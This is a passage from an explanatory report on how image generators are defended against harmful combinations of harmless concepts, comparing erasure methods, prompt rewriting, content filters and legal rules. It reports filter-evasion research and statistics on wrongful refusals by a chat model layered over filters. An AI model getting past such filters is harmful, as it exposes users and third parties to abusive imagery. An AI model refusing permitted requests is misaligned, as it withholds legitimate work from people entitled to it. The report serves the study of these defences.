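On average, COGFD raised the defence rate by about 15 percentage points and reduced retention by half a point. It hardly changed how often the model drew both concepts when given safe prompts, so it doesn't seem to have damaged the model's general ability to combine concepts. Of the defences that raised the defence rate by more than a few points, it did the least damage. But about six in ten prompts still produced the harmful combination, and COGFD was only 3.5 points better than a negative prompt, which tells the generator what to avoid and needs no training.

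The revised paper describes "a severe safety and utility trade-off" and says that KSCU, which had the highest defence rate, also lost the most retention. But by the paper's own figures, RECE lost more retention than KSCU and defended less well, so the more effective defences did not consistently lose more retention.

COGFD's retention of unrelated concepts (NCR) fell from 88.52% to 74.48%, which seems to support the paper's view, but there are reasons to doubt the comparison. The revised paper measures NCR with the benchmark's other harmful combinations, so part of the fall could be protection spreading to other pairs. The starting figure is also hard to explain, because unedited SDXL drew both concepts for only 76.78% of all the harmful-combination prompts. If the correct starting point is near 77%, COGFD lost only two or three points. By the same comparison, even the system prompt, which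 leaves the model's weights unchanged, appears to lose ten points.

The base model is one likely reason COGFD did so much better in Nie and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and are difficult to apply to SDXL. They also ran every method with its default settings, which may be too weak for a larger model, whereas Nie and colleagues' retention experiment continued each edit until the pair was gone. Tuning COGFD for SDXL might raise its defence rate, but longer training could also reduce retention further.

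The prompts and scoring also differ. HarmfulCmb uses short phrases that resemble those in COGFD's graph, while TwoHamsters uses detailed scene descriptions in many styles. People judged the HarmfulCmb pictures, whereas the TwoHamsters evaluator largely checks whether both objects are present. These differences don't fully explain why one edit succeeded and another failed with the same model and settings, so a developer would have to test each pair separately.

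### Would making concepts independent help?

In the April version, Zhang and colleagues suggest a mathematical goal for future defences. They want to make the two concepts independent, so that

$$P(A\mid B)\approx P(A)$$

Here $P(A)$ is the probability that concept $A$ appears in a picture, and $P(A\mid B)$ is the probability that it appears when $B$ does. If the two are equal, drawing $B$ doesn't change how likely $A$ is to appear.

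Making the two concepts independent would not stop a user who asks for both. If each concept appears in 95% of the pictures when a prompt requests the pair, and the two are independent, both appear in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the pictures. FLUX.1 is already close to independence, yet its defence rate is nearly zero. It draws almost everything a prompt asks for, so the presence of one concept can hardly change the chance of the other.

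To prevent the pair, a defence needs a low joint probability, $P(A\cap B)$, whenever a prompt asks for both. Basic probability gives a lower limit:

$$P(A\cap B)\ \ge\ P(A)+P(B)-1$$

If a prompt asks for concepts A and B, but both may appear together in at most 1% of pictures, the model must leave out at least one of them in the rest, so $P(A)+P(B)$ cannot exceed 1.01. For example, it might draw each concept in half of the pictures and both in 1%. Then $P(A)$ is 50% but $P(A\mid B)$ is only 2%, so the concepts are strongly dependent. When a prompt asks for only one concept, the model should draw it as reliably as before.

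Independence would help with a different problem, where the generator adds something the user didn't request. Suppose a model draws watermelon in 2% of picnic scenes, but in 15% of those that include a Black person. Making the two concepts independent would remove the difference and the racist association the model learned from its training data. This is worthwhile, but the TwoHamsters prompts don't test it because they all ask for both concepts.

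Greater independence between concepts might even make harmful combinations easier to draw. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models on coloured handwritten digits. When the training data contained only some of the digit-and-colour pairs, a standard model gave the requested digit and colour in just 33% of its pictures. Adding a training penalty that makes the model treat attributes as independent improved its ability to combine them, especially when some combinations were missing from the training data.

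Their definition of independence differs from the one Zhang and colleagues propose. It says that, given a particular picture $X$, knowing the digit gives no further information about the colour:

$$p(C_1,C_2\mid X)=p(C_1\mid X)\,p(C_2\mid X)$$

The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence, and coloured digits are much simpler than scenes. But it suggests that separating concepts more cleanly can make a model better at combining them.

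Gaudi and colleagues also use a formula for "A and not B" that comes closer to what a safety measure needs. If $S_0$, $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the model's scores without a prompt, with $A$ and with $B$, the combined score is

$$S=S_0+S_A-S_B$$

Given a request for a mosque with a pig, a system could use this formula to draw a mosque while steering away from pigs. It would still need a rule for recognising the pair and for choosing which concept to drop. Gaudi and colleagues did not test the formula as a safety measure.

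*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a related geometric idea. It edits the matrices that produce cross-attention keys, balancing how strongly it suppresses a target concept against how well it preserves neighbouring ones. But it erases single concepts, such as a dog or a ship, and doesn't try to stop two concepts from being combined.

A rule based only on which objects appear ignores how they are arranged, so it would treat a sealed bottle of wine on the back seat the same as a driver drinking at the wheel. The ideal defence would lower the probability of the harmful relationship without affecting harmless arrangements. COGFD's loss can't separate the two unless the phrases in its graph specify the relationship, which is a reason to prefer "child drinking wine" to "child and wine" as a target.

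### Many pairs, changing meanings and legitimate uses

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of concepts, and each COGFD edit needs its own graph and fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested erasure on only ten of their 51 pairs because of the computation required. COGFD's graph covers many wordings of one theme, but someone still has to anticipate the theme.

A public generator would also need many edits in the same model, but Nie and colleagues tested each HarmfulCmb theme separately. Themes often share a concept. For example, "child" is in forbidden pairs with wine, cigarettes, guns and steering wheels, so many edits would change predictions involving children, even though each edit is meant to preserve the concept of a child.

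Research on erasing single concepts shows how such side effects can build up. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* tested 100 successive edits on a celebrity-erasure task. Without the paper's safeguards against interference between edits, a classifier recognised the celebrity in 54.4% of pictures of people the model was meant to keep. With the safeguards, this rose to 65.9%, and FID on ordinary captions improved from 107.2 to 46.2. The safeguards also made erasure slightly less complete, with recognition of the erased celebrities rising from 0.3% to 3.5%.

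Grouping related targets can also help. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) erases concepts in the same broader category together, which cut the added weights from 28.5 to 7.1 megabytes. According to the paper, this may work less well when targets have little in common. That could be a problem for TwoHamsters, where combinations such as a mosque with a pig and a banana with milk share no obvious category.

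Meanings also change after the developer finishes an edit. Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue in *GrOCE* that new unwanted concepts appear too unpredictably for anyone to maintain a complete list in advance. Their method removes a concept and closely related ones from the prompt when the model is used, without retraining. For "bear", it also finds "grizzly" and "panda". A hosted service could update its list of unwanted concepts in minutes.

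Even a correct list would block legitimate pictures. A history teacher may want an illustration of children working in a nineteenth-century cotton mill, and a health campaign may need one of a pregnant woman smoking. Both match HarmfulCmb themes. Fire at Notre-Dame is one of the TwoHamsters pairs, but a news site might want to illustrate an article about the 2019 fire. Pictures that pair Black people with cotton can be racist, but a museum explaining slavery would probably need them.

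An edit to the weights applies to every user, whatever their purpose. It makes most sense for combinations with almost no acceptable use, such as sexual imagery of children. For other combinations, a developer needs a defence that varies with context, though users can lie about their purpose, for example by claiming to be a history teacher.

### Acting on the prompt as the picture forms

Some newer methods leave the model's weights unchanged and change how the generator uses each prompt. One of these is HGSS, which Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) introduced in October in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*. They use "compositional" to mean removing one concept from a prompt that contains several. HGSS therefore doesn't prevent harmful pairs, but it deals with two problems that a defence against pairs would also face.

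Users can name a specific example of a forbidden concept instead of the concept itself. A method told to erase mammals may still draw a poodle because the prompt never uses the word "mammal". HGSS looks up each word in WordNet, a database that records which words name types of other things, so it recognises a poodle as a mammal. It also checks whole phrases, so a baseball bat doesn't count as a mammal. On a benchmark called SEE, this reduced the score for missed examples from 29.54 to 10.02, where lower is better.

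A removed object's attributes can also move to another object. If a method removes the car from "a yellow car and a green tree", the tree may turn yellow. HGSS adjusts the prompt's embeddings during the first 60% of denoising, while the layout is still forming, so that each remaining object keeps its own description. This roughly halved attribute leakage.

A defence against pairs could use the same lookup to detect that "a toddler with a glass of merlot" contains both a child and wine, and then remove only the wine. Dai and colleagues did not test this. They ran HGSS on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it would also need testing on newer models.

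### Reasoning about the scene first

Another approach is to use a language model to assess what a picture would mean before the generator makes it. In principle, this could handle pairs of concepts that nobody has listed, take account of a stated purpose and leave the generator's abilities intact. A developer could also update the check by changing its written policy.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, built a system called VALOR that covers harm from "the combination of neutral elements". One of their examples is pole dancing, which may be acceptable at a party but not at a funeral or in a session of congress. VALOR keeps a list $\mathcal{L}$ of sensitive places and a list $\mathcal{A}$ of inappropriate acts. It flags a prompt $p$ when both of these hold:

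$$\max_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\cos\big(f(p),f(\ell)\big)>\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\cos\big(f(p),f(a)\big)>\tau$$

The function $f$ turns text into an embedding, and $\tau$ is a threshold. A language model then rewrites the flagged prompt to remove the problem while keeping as much of the user's intention as possible. If the picture still fails a safety check, VALOR generates a new one in a safer style, such as an illustration.

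A list of 100 places and a list of 100 acts cover 10,000 combinations with only 200 entries. But the rule treats every pairing across the lists as equally bad. If a developer listed mosques and temples as places and pigs as forbidden there, VALOR would also flag a roast pig offered at a Chinese temple, which is an ordinary custom.

Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR on 412 prompts they wrote for this kind of harm. With Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter language model, VALOR missed at most 4.4% of the harmful prompts, while with a smaller model it missed 18.7% in some tests. With Llama, between 91.5% and 100% of the pictures were safe, depending on the generator. The improvement was modest, because two generators already produced safe pictures 86.1% and 87.5% of the time without VALOR. The test also favours the system, since the same researchers chose both the prompts and the kinds of combination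 it looks for.

Some developers now include a similar step in the generator itself. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an image generator with a reasoning model that rewrites each request, mainly to clarify vague instructions. It can also detect an unsafe request and rewrite it before drawing begins. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a model that also examines the picture generated from the prompt, then keeps or changes the prompt. This could catch a harmful arrangement that the words alone didn't reveal.

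*Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) found that models that both understand and generate images consistently produced less unsafe output when asked to plan the picture first. The plans tended to describe the scene in more neutral terms. But the protection was fragile, because the same ability to interpret and expand a request could also make the result more harmful.

A generator that interprets prompts well does not necessarily prevent harm. In the revised TwoHamsters test, OpenAI's GPT-image-2 had a defence rate of only 15.95% on 510 text prompts, though OpenAI's policy may permit many of the requested pictures. When it drew both concepts, the evaluator judged only 4.22% of the results safe.

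Reasoning can also prevent only the harms that the reasoning model recognises. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, the best system missed more than a quarter of the sets of images that were harmless alone but unsafe together. Bigger models did not always do better. InternVL3, an open model with eight billion parameters, caught 60.98% of the unsafe sets, slightly more than GPT-5.4, while the similarly sized Qwen3-VL caught 40.42%. A model that reads the prompt might do better, because the prompt is clearer evidence of what the user wants than the finished images used in that test.

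Rewriting prompts can also change innocent requests that are mistaken for harmful ones. The teacher who asked for children in a cotton mill might receive children in a classroom, with no explanation. A service could avoid this by telling users when it changes a prompt and letting them explain what the picture is for.

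## Screening prompts and finished images

Unlike erasure, a content filter cannot damage the generator's other abilities. Its value depends on whether it recognises a harmful combination and lets harmless pictures of the same concepts pass.

### How filters decide

A list of blocked words cannot stop harmful combinations, because users need both "mosque" and "pig" for harmless prompts. A text classifier trained on labelled examples instead turns the whole prompt into an embedding and scores it for harm.

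Image classifiers work in a similar way. The safety checker that ships with Stable Diffusion computes the picture's CLIP features $f(x)$ and compares them with stored features $c_i$ for a short list of sexual concepts. It blocks the picture if, for any concept on the list,

$$\cos\big(f(x),c_i\big)>\tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is that concept's threshold. A picture of a pig in a mosque is close to none of these concepts, so it passes. Other classifiers put a small trained network on top of CLIP. If its training examples show nudity and wounds, the network learns to respond to skin and blood, and an offensive picture without either gets a low score.

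Teaching such a filter about more concepts is not enough, because it has to learn about particular pairs. Suppose a filter gives each concept a fixed number of points and blocks any picture whose total exceeds a threshold $T$. It can block a mosque with a pig and still allow each alone. If it also has to block a car with a wine bottle, then

$$(\text{mosque}+\text{pig})+(\text{car}+\text{bottle})>2T$$

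The same four numbers also give the totals for two harmless pairs, a mosque with a car and a pig with a bottle. At least one of those totals must also exceed $T$, so the filter will block a harmless picture. Real classifiers can avoid this if they have a layer that learns how concepts interact, but they need examples of the pairs to learn from.

A vision-language judge, such as LlavaGuard, looks at the picture and answers a question about it in words. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, have their judge choose between "A" for safe and "B" for unsafe. They then take the gap between the model's internal scores for the two letters, $z_A$ and $z_B$. The usual way to turn such a gap into a number between 0 and 1 is

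$$\hat u=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_A-z_B}}$$

The developer blocks the picture when $\hat u$ exceeds a chosen threshold. The general training of this kind of judge may cover why a pig in a mosque is insulting, but the judge may never use that information if its safety training and policy cover only explicit harm.

Lee, Yoon and Kang also prove a limit that applies to every defence. Let $u(G\mid c)$ be the average unsafe score of the pictures that system $G$ produces for prompt $c$, and let $G^*$ be the unprotected generator. Then

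$$u(G\mid c)\ \ge\ u(G^*\mid c)-\mathrm{TV}\big(G(\cdot\mid c),\,G^*(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and defended systems give to any set of pictures. If a prompt originally produces a harmful picture 90% of the time and a defence cuts this to 10%, the distance for that prompt must be at least 0.8. The inequality requires no change for harmless prompts, which a filter or rewriting step can leave alone but an edit to the weights tends to affect as well. The paper's own system uses a language model to rewrite only risky prompts and a vision-language judge to check the result. This system produced 16.7% to 60.0% fewer inappropriate images than strong defences that change the model.

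### Existing filters on TwoHamsters

Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing filters on a fifth of their benchmark, which is about 1,170 harmful combinations, judging by the percentages. The table gives each filter's recall, the share of these combinations it flagged, overall and for four of the ten categories. The last two rows are for detectors that the researchers trained on the rest of the benchmark.

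| Filter | All (%) | Hate (%) | Self-harm (%) | Sexual (%) | Violence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NSFW-I | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.19 | 0.00 |
| PerspectiveVision | 18.56 | 16.73 | 47.86 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| MultiHeaded | 21.73 | 29.18 | 35.04 | 15.58 | 48.54 |
| LlavaGuard | 41.06 | 28.40 | 76.07 | 9.74 | 75.73 |
| Q16 | 52.69 | 47.08 | 88.03 | 8.44 | 92.23 |
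| NSFW-T (reads the prompt) | 81.52 | 98.05 | 64.96 | 76.62 | 88.35 |
| MCCU-ViT (trained on the pairs) | 99.49 | 99.61 | 100.0 | 99.35 | 99.03 |
| MCCU-VLM (trained on the pairs) | 98.63 | 99.61 | 99.15 | 99.35 | 99.03 |

The Stable Diffusion checker flagged nothing. NSFW-I, which looks for sexual images, flagged about eight pictures, all in the sexual category. LlavaGuard and Q16, a broader classifier built on CLIP, did much better on violence and self-harm. Many of the self-harm pairs, such as a razor with an arm, look obviously dangerous. The sexual pairs, such as a banana and milk, rely more on suggestion, and LlavaGuard and Q16 each missed about nine in ten of them.

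These results show that developers can't rely on the older image filters to catch harmful combinations. Recall alone can't establish whether any of the other filters is good enough to use, because a filter that blocked every picture would have a recall of 100%. Zhang and colleagues describe the figures as a measure of the benchmark's coverage, not of real-world performance.

The results lack a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a filter flags. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks for a harmful combination. Out of a million requests, NSFW-T would catch about 815 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If it also flagged 1% of harmless requests, it would block about 10,000 of them, and at 20%, about 200,000. Its high recall is a little suspicious because the researchers kept explicit risk words out of the prompts. The filter may be reacting to the tone of prompts written to bring out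 a harm, or it may flag a large share of all prompts.

The benchmark's single-concept prompts would provide part of the missing test, since a good filter should pass nearly all of them. The rest of the test would need harmless pictures of the listed pairs.

### Training a filter on harmful combinations

The results for the two trained detectors complicate the paper's conclusion. MCCU-ViT missed about six of the test images and MCCU-VLM about 16. Zhang and colleagues say they adapted the detectors from MultiHeaded and LlavaGuard with only minor changes, and they attribute the existing filters' failures to missing training data rather than architecture.

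The way the two detectors were trained gives some support for this. In both, the researchers froze the part that processes the image. For MCCU-ViT, they trained only small classifiers on top of it. For MCCU-VLM, they adjusted only the language model, using 9,379 examples with written explanations of the harm. The image features must therefore have already contained enough information to recognise these pairs, and the older filters had not learned to connect those features with harm.

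This is hard to reconcile with the claim that current safeguards are "fundamentally inadequate" and need logic-oriented alignment. If filters fail because nobody trained them on harmful combinations, a developer can collect examples and train them. This adds data to the filter's training set, whereas data filtering removes data from the generator's. Both change training data, though, and training the filter worked very well on the benchmark's own test.

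It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the benchmark. MCCU-ViT, which is also the benchmark's evaluator, uses a lookup table of known pairs. MultiHeaded has no such table, so training data alone doesn't explain the difference between the two. Without the table, MCCU-ViT's harm classifier is 80% accurate, which is a better measure of how extra examples affect an ordinary classifier. MCCU-VLM is stronger evidence, because Zhang and colleagues describe no lookup table for it. But both detectors were trained on the same 51 pairs that appear in the test, and neither result includes a false-positive rate.

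MCCU-ViT's scores match human ratings less closely on unfamiliar combinations. The correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.49 on HarmfulCmb, so a straight-line fit to the scores would explain about 24% of the variation in human ratings instead of 69%. Zhang and colleagues describe the HarmfulCmb combinations as completely unseen, but that dataset's themes include Muslims with pork, children drinking and drink-driving, all of which resemble TwoHamsters pairs. Unless the researchers left those themes out, the test included some familiar combinations, and the true drop may be larger.

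They call MCCU-ViT a "benchmark-specific evaluator rather than a deployable, general-purpose filter", partly because the meanings of combinations keep changing. That seems right, but a hosted service could still use the same method for a list of combinations it has decided to block, and add a vision-language judge to check whether the arrangement is harmful. To find out whether training on some pairs helps a detector recognize others, researchers could train it on 40 of the 51 pairs and test it on the remaining 11, together with harmless pictures of the same concepts.

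### Filters and explicit harm

Filters do better on the harms they were built for, though each has large gaps. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* added filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how many of its risky prompts still produced a harmful picture in two attempts. Three of the filters also appear in the TwoHamsters test. The first column averages all 14 categories.

| Filter | All (%) | Explicit pornography (%) | Bloody content (%) | Cartoon characters (%) | Political metaphor (%) |
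|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 97.6 | 67.6 | 82.6 | 88.6 |
| NSFW-I (image) | 66.2 | 17.2 | 67.0 | 82.3 | 88.3 |
| Q16 (image) | 51.0 | 83.4 | 18.0 | 79.0 | 59.5 |
| NSFW-T (prompt) | 24.7 | 1.3 | 26.1 | 58.8 | 17.0 |
| Keyword list (prompt) | 11.9 | 2.1 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| All four together | 8.9 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 14.7 |

(The paper prints an average of 17.0% for NSFW-T, but its 14 category figures average 24.7%. The printed number matches the last category and is probably a copying error.)

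Of the two image filters, NSFW-I blocks most pornography and almost nothing else, while Q16 catches much of the blood but little of the pornography. The researchers conclude that risk is generally easier to spot in a prompt than in a picture, because prompts tend to contain words that reveal it. This advantage disappears when the harm comes from combining harmless concepts, because those prompts need no such words.

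The researchers wrote the keyword list themselves to cover the categories in their dataset, because existing lists missed too many. Its impressive results would probably be worse on prompts from elsewhere. They don't report a false-positive rate here either, and a list long enough to cover drugs, theft, logos and politicians would block many ordinary requests.

The October 2026 study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues is more informative because people rated its 1,500 images and the results include precision, the share of flagged images that were harmful. The researchers ran three moderation systems on these images: OpenAI's free Moderation API, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

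| Harm | OpenAI (%) | Rekognition (%) | ShieldGemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2 / 30.4 | 64.7 / 70.7 | 10.0 / 20.1 |
| Violence and gore | 93.4 / 68.6 | 93.7 / 63.4 | 59.3 / 37.2 |
| Self-harm | 93.3 / 14.9 | 17.5 / 64.9 | 9.4 / 58.5 |
| Hate speech | 3.5 / 4.3 | 100 / 6.8 | 22.4 / 56.0 |
| Stereotypes | 5.2 / 8.2 | 0 / 0 | 9.9 / 31.7 |

OpenAI's system rarely flagged a picture wrongly for sexual content, violence or self-harm, but it missed most of the sexual and self-harm images. Some of those were mild cases that a reasonable policy might allow. About 56 of the roughly 183 sexual images were rated "mild". Even if every sexual image the system caught was among the more serious ones, it would have caught only about 44% of them.

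A different threshold would help with some harms. The study also reports AUC, the probability that a system scores a random harmful image higher than a random harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. OpenAI's system had an AUC of 0.95 for self-harm, and a threshold below the 0.5 used in the test would have caught many more self-harm images. For stereotypes, all three systems had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.49, so no threshold would have made them useful.

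OpenAI probably did poorly on hate because its moderation API checks for hate only in text. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, of which only six, covering self-harm, sexual content and violence, apply to images. The categories for harassment, illegal activity and sexual content involving minors also apply only to text, although the general sexual category may catch sexual images of minors. A developer who used this API alone to check finished images would have no category for most of the harmful combinations in TwoHamsters, including a syringe with white powder.

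Precision also falls when harmful images are rarer than they were in the test. Rekognition's figures for sexual content imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the non-sexual pictures. At that rate, only about 12% of its flags would be correct on a service where 1% of pictures are sexual. It may wrongly flag a smaller share of everyday pictures, since many of the non-sexual test images came from prompts for gore and other harms.

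The human labels are less certain for hate and stereotypes, the harms most similar to those that come from combining harmless concepts. The eight raters, all of Greek cultural background, agreed closely on sexual content and violence but less on hate and stereotypes, which depend more on cultural knowledge.

### Filters in hosted services

Hosted services usually combine several filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports how much each filter catches. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke them. The prompt filter would have caught 77.2% of those 685 and the image filter 87.3%. Together they would have caught 96.1%, leaving 27 images.

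If the two filters failed independently, they would both miss 22.8% × 12.7%, or 2.9%, of the harmful pictures. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the second filter added nearly as much protection as independence would predict. This may not hold for harmful combinations, because two filters that follow the same policy will both miss a combination that the policy doesn't cover.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the system reasons about the request before drawing and may turn it into something safe. In this mode, 6.7% of the pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The filters caught a smaller share of these pictures: 87.5% together, and 47.8% for the prompt filter alone. The system had probably already dealt with the most obvious requests, leaving harder cases for the filters. In both modes, just under 1% of attempts ended with a harmful picture that the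 filters would have missed.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI added a check that considers an uploaded picture and the editing instruction together, which is useful when each looks harmless separately. An unsafe picture reached the user for 1.09% of adversarial prompts with the main model and 1.41% with a second model, Flare. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

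The results differ more by category. For sexual prompts, the main model's service blocked 89.1% of attempts and let unsafe pictures through in 0.52%. For prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, it blocked 10.2% and let unsafe pictures through in 2.86%. Excluding attempts that ended in a safe picture, the filters stopped over 99% of the sexual ones but only about 78% of those involving wrongdoing, where the harm is often less visible. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a later card, for Images 2.6, so the newest service may perform differently.

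OpenAI reports that 99.1% of adversarial attempts with Images 2.0 ended safely, yet GPT-image-2, from the same generation, had a defence rate of only 15.95% on TwoHamsters. The results differ partly because OpenAI's grader applies OpenAI's policy, while the TwoHamsters evaluator mostly checks for the two objects. OpenAI's grader could also miss the same subtle insults that the filters miss, and count them as safe.

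The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no rate for wrongly blocked requests. An older document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), does. It compares the prompt and image filters alone with the same filters plus refusals by the chat model:

| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only (%) | Unsafe output, with chat refusals (%) | Wrongful refusal, filters only (%) | Wrongful refusal, with chat refusals (%) |
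|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Generated automatically | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Letting the chat model refuse requests prevented some unsafe pictures, but it more than doubled wrongful refusals on the first set. The tradeoff was worse on the automatically generated set, where unsafe output fell by 0.6 points and wrongful refusals rose by 6.9. Wrongful refusals were rare on prompts based on real use, so most users would seldom have encountered one, though people whose work involves sensitive subjects probably encountered them more often.

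OpenAI also published error rates for a classifier that checks whether an uploaded photograph shows a child. It needed the classifier because the service did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children at launch. The classifier found 97% of the children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled as a child showed something else. OpenAI had deliberately tuned it to treat uncertain cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own photographs. Wrongly blocking those adults is reasonable when it helps prevent one of the most serious harmful combinations, but it would be hard to justify for a less serious one, such as a car with a wine bottle.

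For abuse imagery, OpenAI also uses a tool from Thorn to compare uploads with a database of known images. Matching can't find newly generated pictures, so a Thorn classifier checks both uploads and finished images for new material. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers of this kind and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish how well they work. This makes it hard for smaller developers to choose between them.

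Google also uses several layers of safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card describes safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For a related video model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists "advanced production filters" and a digital watermark, which helps people identify generated content but doesn't prevent it. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Nano Banana Pro*, one user complained that the image filter was blocking entire categories of clothing and had made the tool useless for professional fashion work. The complaint shows how false positives can hurt a business, though not how often they occur.

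Researchers have used this method to get past every type of filter they have tested, including several filters combined. Catch rates on ordinary test prompts therefore probably overstate how well filters protect against a determined user.

### Why open-weight models lose this protection

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its filters without making the generator work any less well. Giakoumoglou and colleagues switched them off for their tests.

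The publisher of a downloaded model also can't monitor its use or suspend accounts, as a hosted service can. Users can make thousands of attempts unnoticed, and they have no reason to install an update that blocks more pictures.

Filters still help when another company offers an open-weight model through its own website or app, since that company controls what its users see. Websites where people post generated pictures can also screen uploads. When people run the model themselves, the publisher has to rely on its earlier changes to the training data and weights. Removing the Stable Diffusion checker makes no difference to the combinations in TwoHamsters, because the checker never caught any of them.

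## Meeting legal and voluntary requirements

Rules for image generators can require a method, such as removing abuse material from the training data, or a result, such as a generator that doesn't produce such material. Most current rules concern sexual images of children and sexual images of real people made without their consent. A generator can produce both kinds by combining concepts that are lawful on their own. Lawmakers have paid much less attention to images whose harm lies in what the combination means, such as a picture of a mosque with a pig, so developers must mostly set their own policies on them.

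### Pledges to keep children and sexual content apart

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit organisation, launched a set of child-safety principles for AI companies. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) turns these principles into specific recommendations. Developers should avoid data sources known to contain abuse material, search their existing data for it, remove and report what they find, and document these procedures. These recommendations all address images that are harmful by themselves.

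Another recommendation, aimed at the combination, is that developers who train an open-source model should "make best efforts to not include images/videos of children" in datasets that contain adult sexual content. The wording is stricter for models built to make people look younger, whose training data should contain no adult sexual content. Developers of other models can choose which of the two to remove.

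Thorn cites the coloured-shape experiments by Okawa and colleagues as background and expects the separation to have a "significant" impact. But Thorn sets no maximum error rate for the detector, so a developer could follow the recommendation in good faith and still release a model that can combine the two. The recommendation doesn't apply to closed models, for which Thorn recommends checking prompts and outputs for abusive material.

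Thorn's *Generative AI Principles* lists eleven companies that have committed to the principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Midjourney and Black Forest Labs are not among them.

The companies word their commitments differently. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in the training data for its image, video and audio models, without limiting this to open-source models or to "best efforts". Meta (2024) committed to the broader principles "to be applied as appropriate", which leaves it more discretion.

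No regulator enforces these pledges, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to report. Stability AI committed to publishing a transparency report every year from 2025, and Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) gave the first annual update on the whole initiative that October. Such reports can describe a company's filter, but outsiders can't judge how well it worked without the training data or the filter's error rates.

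NIST also recommends methods in Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues' *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), but the report is guidance, so developers don't have to follow it or prove compliance. Its section on preventing harm covers only child abuse imagery and nonconsensual intimate images. The law firm Baker McKenzie suggests in *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* that the same practices would suit other harmful synthetic content. That is reasonable for gore, which a classifier can recognise in a training image, but much less so for harmful combinations of concepts that a developer needs to keep.

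### The EU ban on abusive image generators

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act that have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans also cover systems that alter existing pictures in these ways.

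A provider may not release a system intended for either purpose. A general-purpose generator is also illegal if it meets both of these conditions:

- Producing the banned material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

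The duty is therefore based on the result, but a provider can meet it with adequate safeguards, even if they sometimes fail. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material. The regulation's introductory notes list examples, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content classifiers and abuse detection, none of which is compulsory. A record of deleted training images would help show that a provider used a recognised method, but not that the method worked.

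The regulation doesn't set a numerical threshold for "reproducible". The filtered models that Creţu and colleagues tested needed 9 or 12 attempts to produce a harmless stand-in, and most people would probably call a harmful result at that rate reproducible. It is less clear whether one success in 10,000 attempts would count. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how the bans apply, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

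The words "significant technical modification" matter most to publishers of open-weight models. Switching off a separate safety checker takes little effort, so a publisher who relied on one alone would probably be at risk. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it takes some skill and suitable pictures, but far less work than training a new model.

This kind of misuse is foreseeable. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* reports that in May 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse imagery, found a guide to building models from existing abuse images. The European Union expects providers to correct misuse in ways that are reasonable given how they released the system, and this applies to open-source releases too. Publishers can't recall downloaded copies, so they have good reason to put protection into the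 weights before release.

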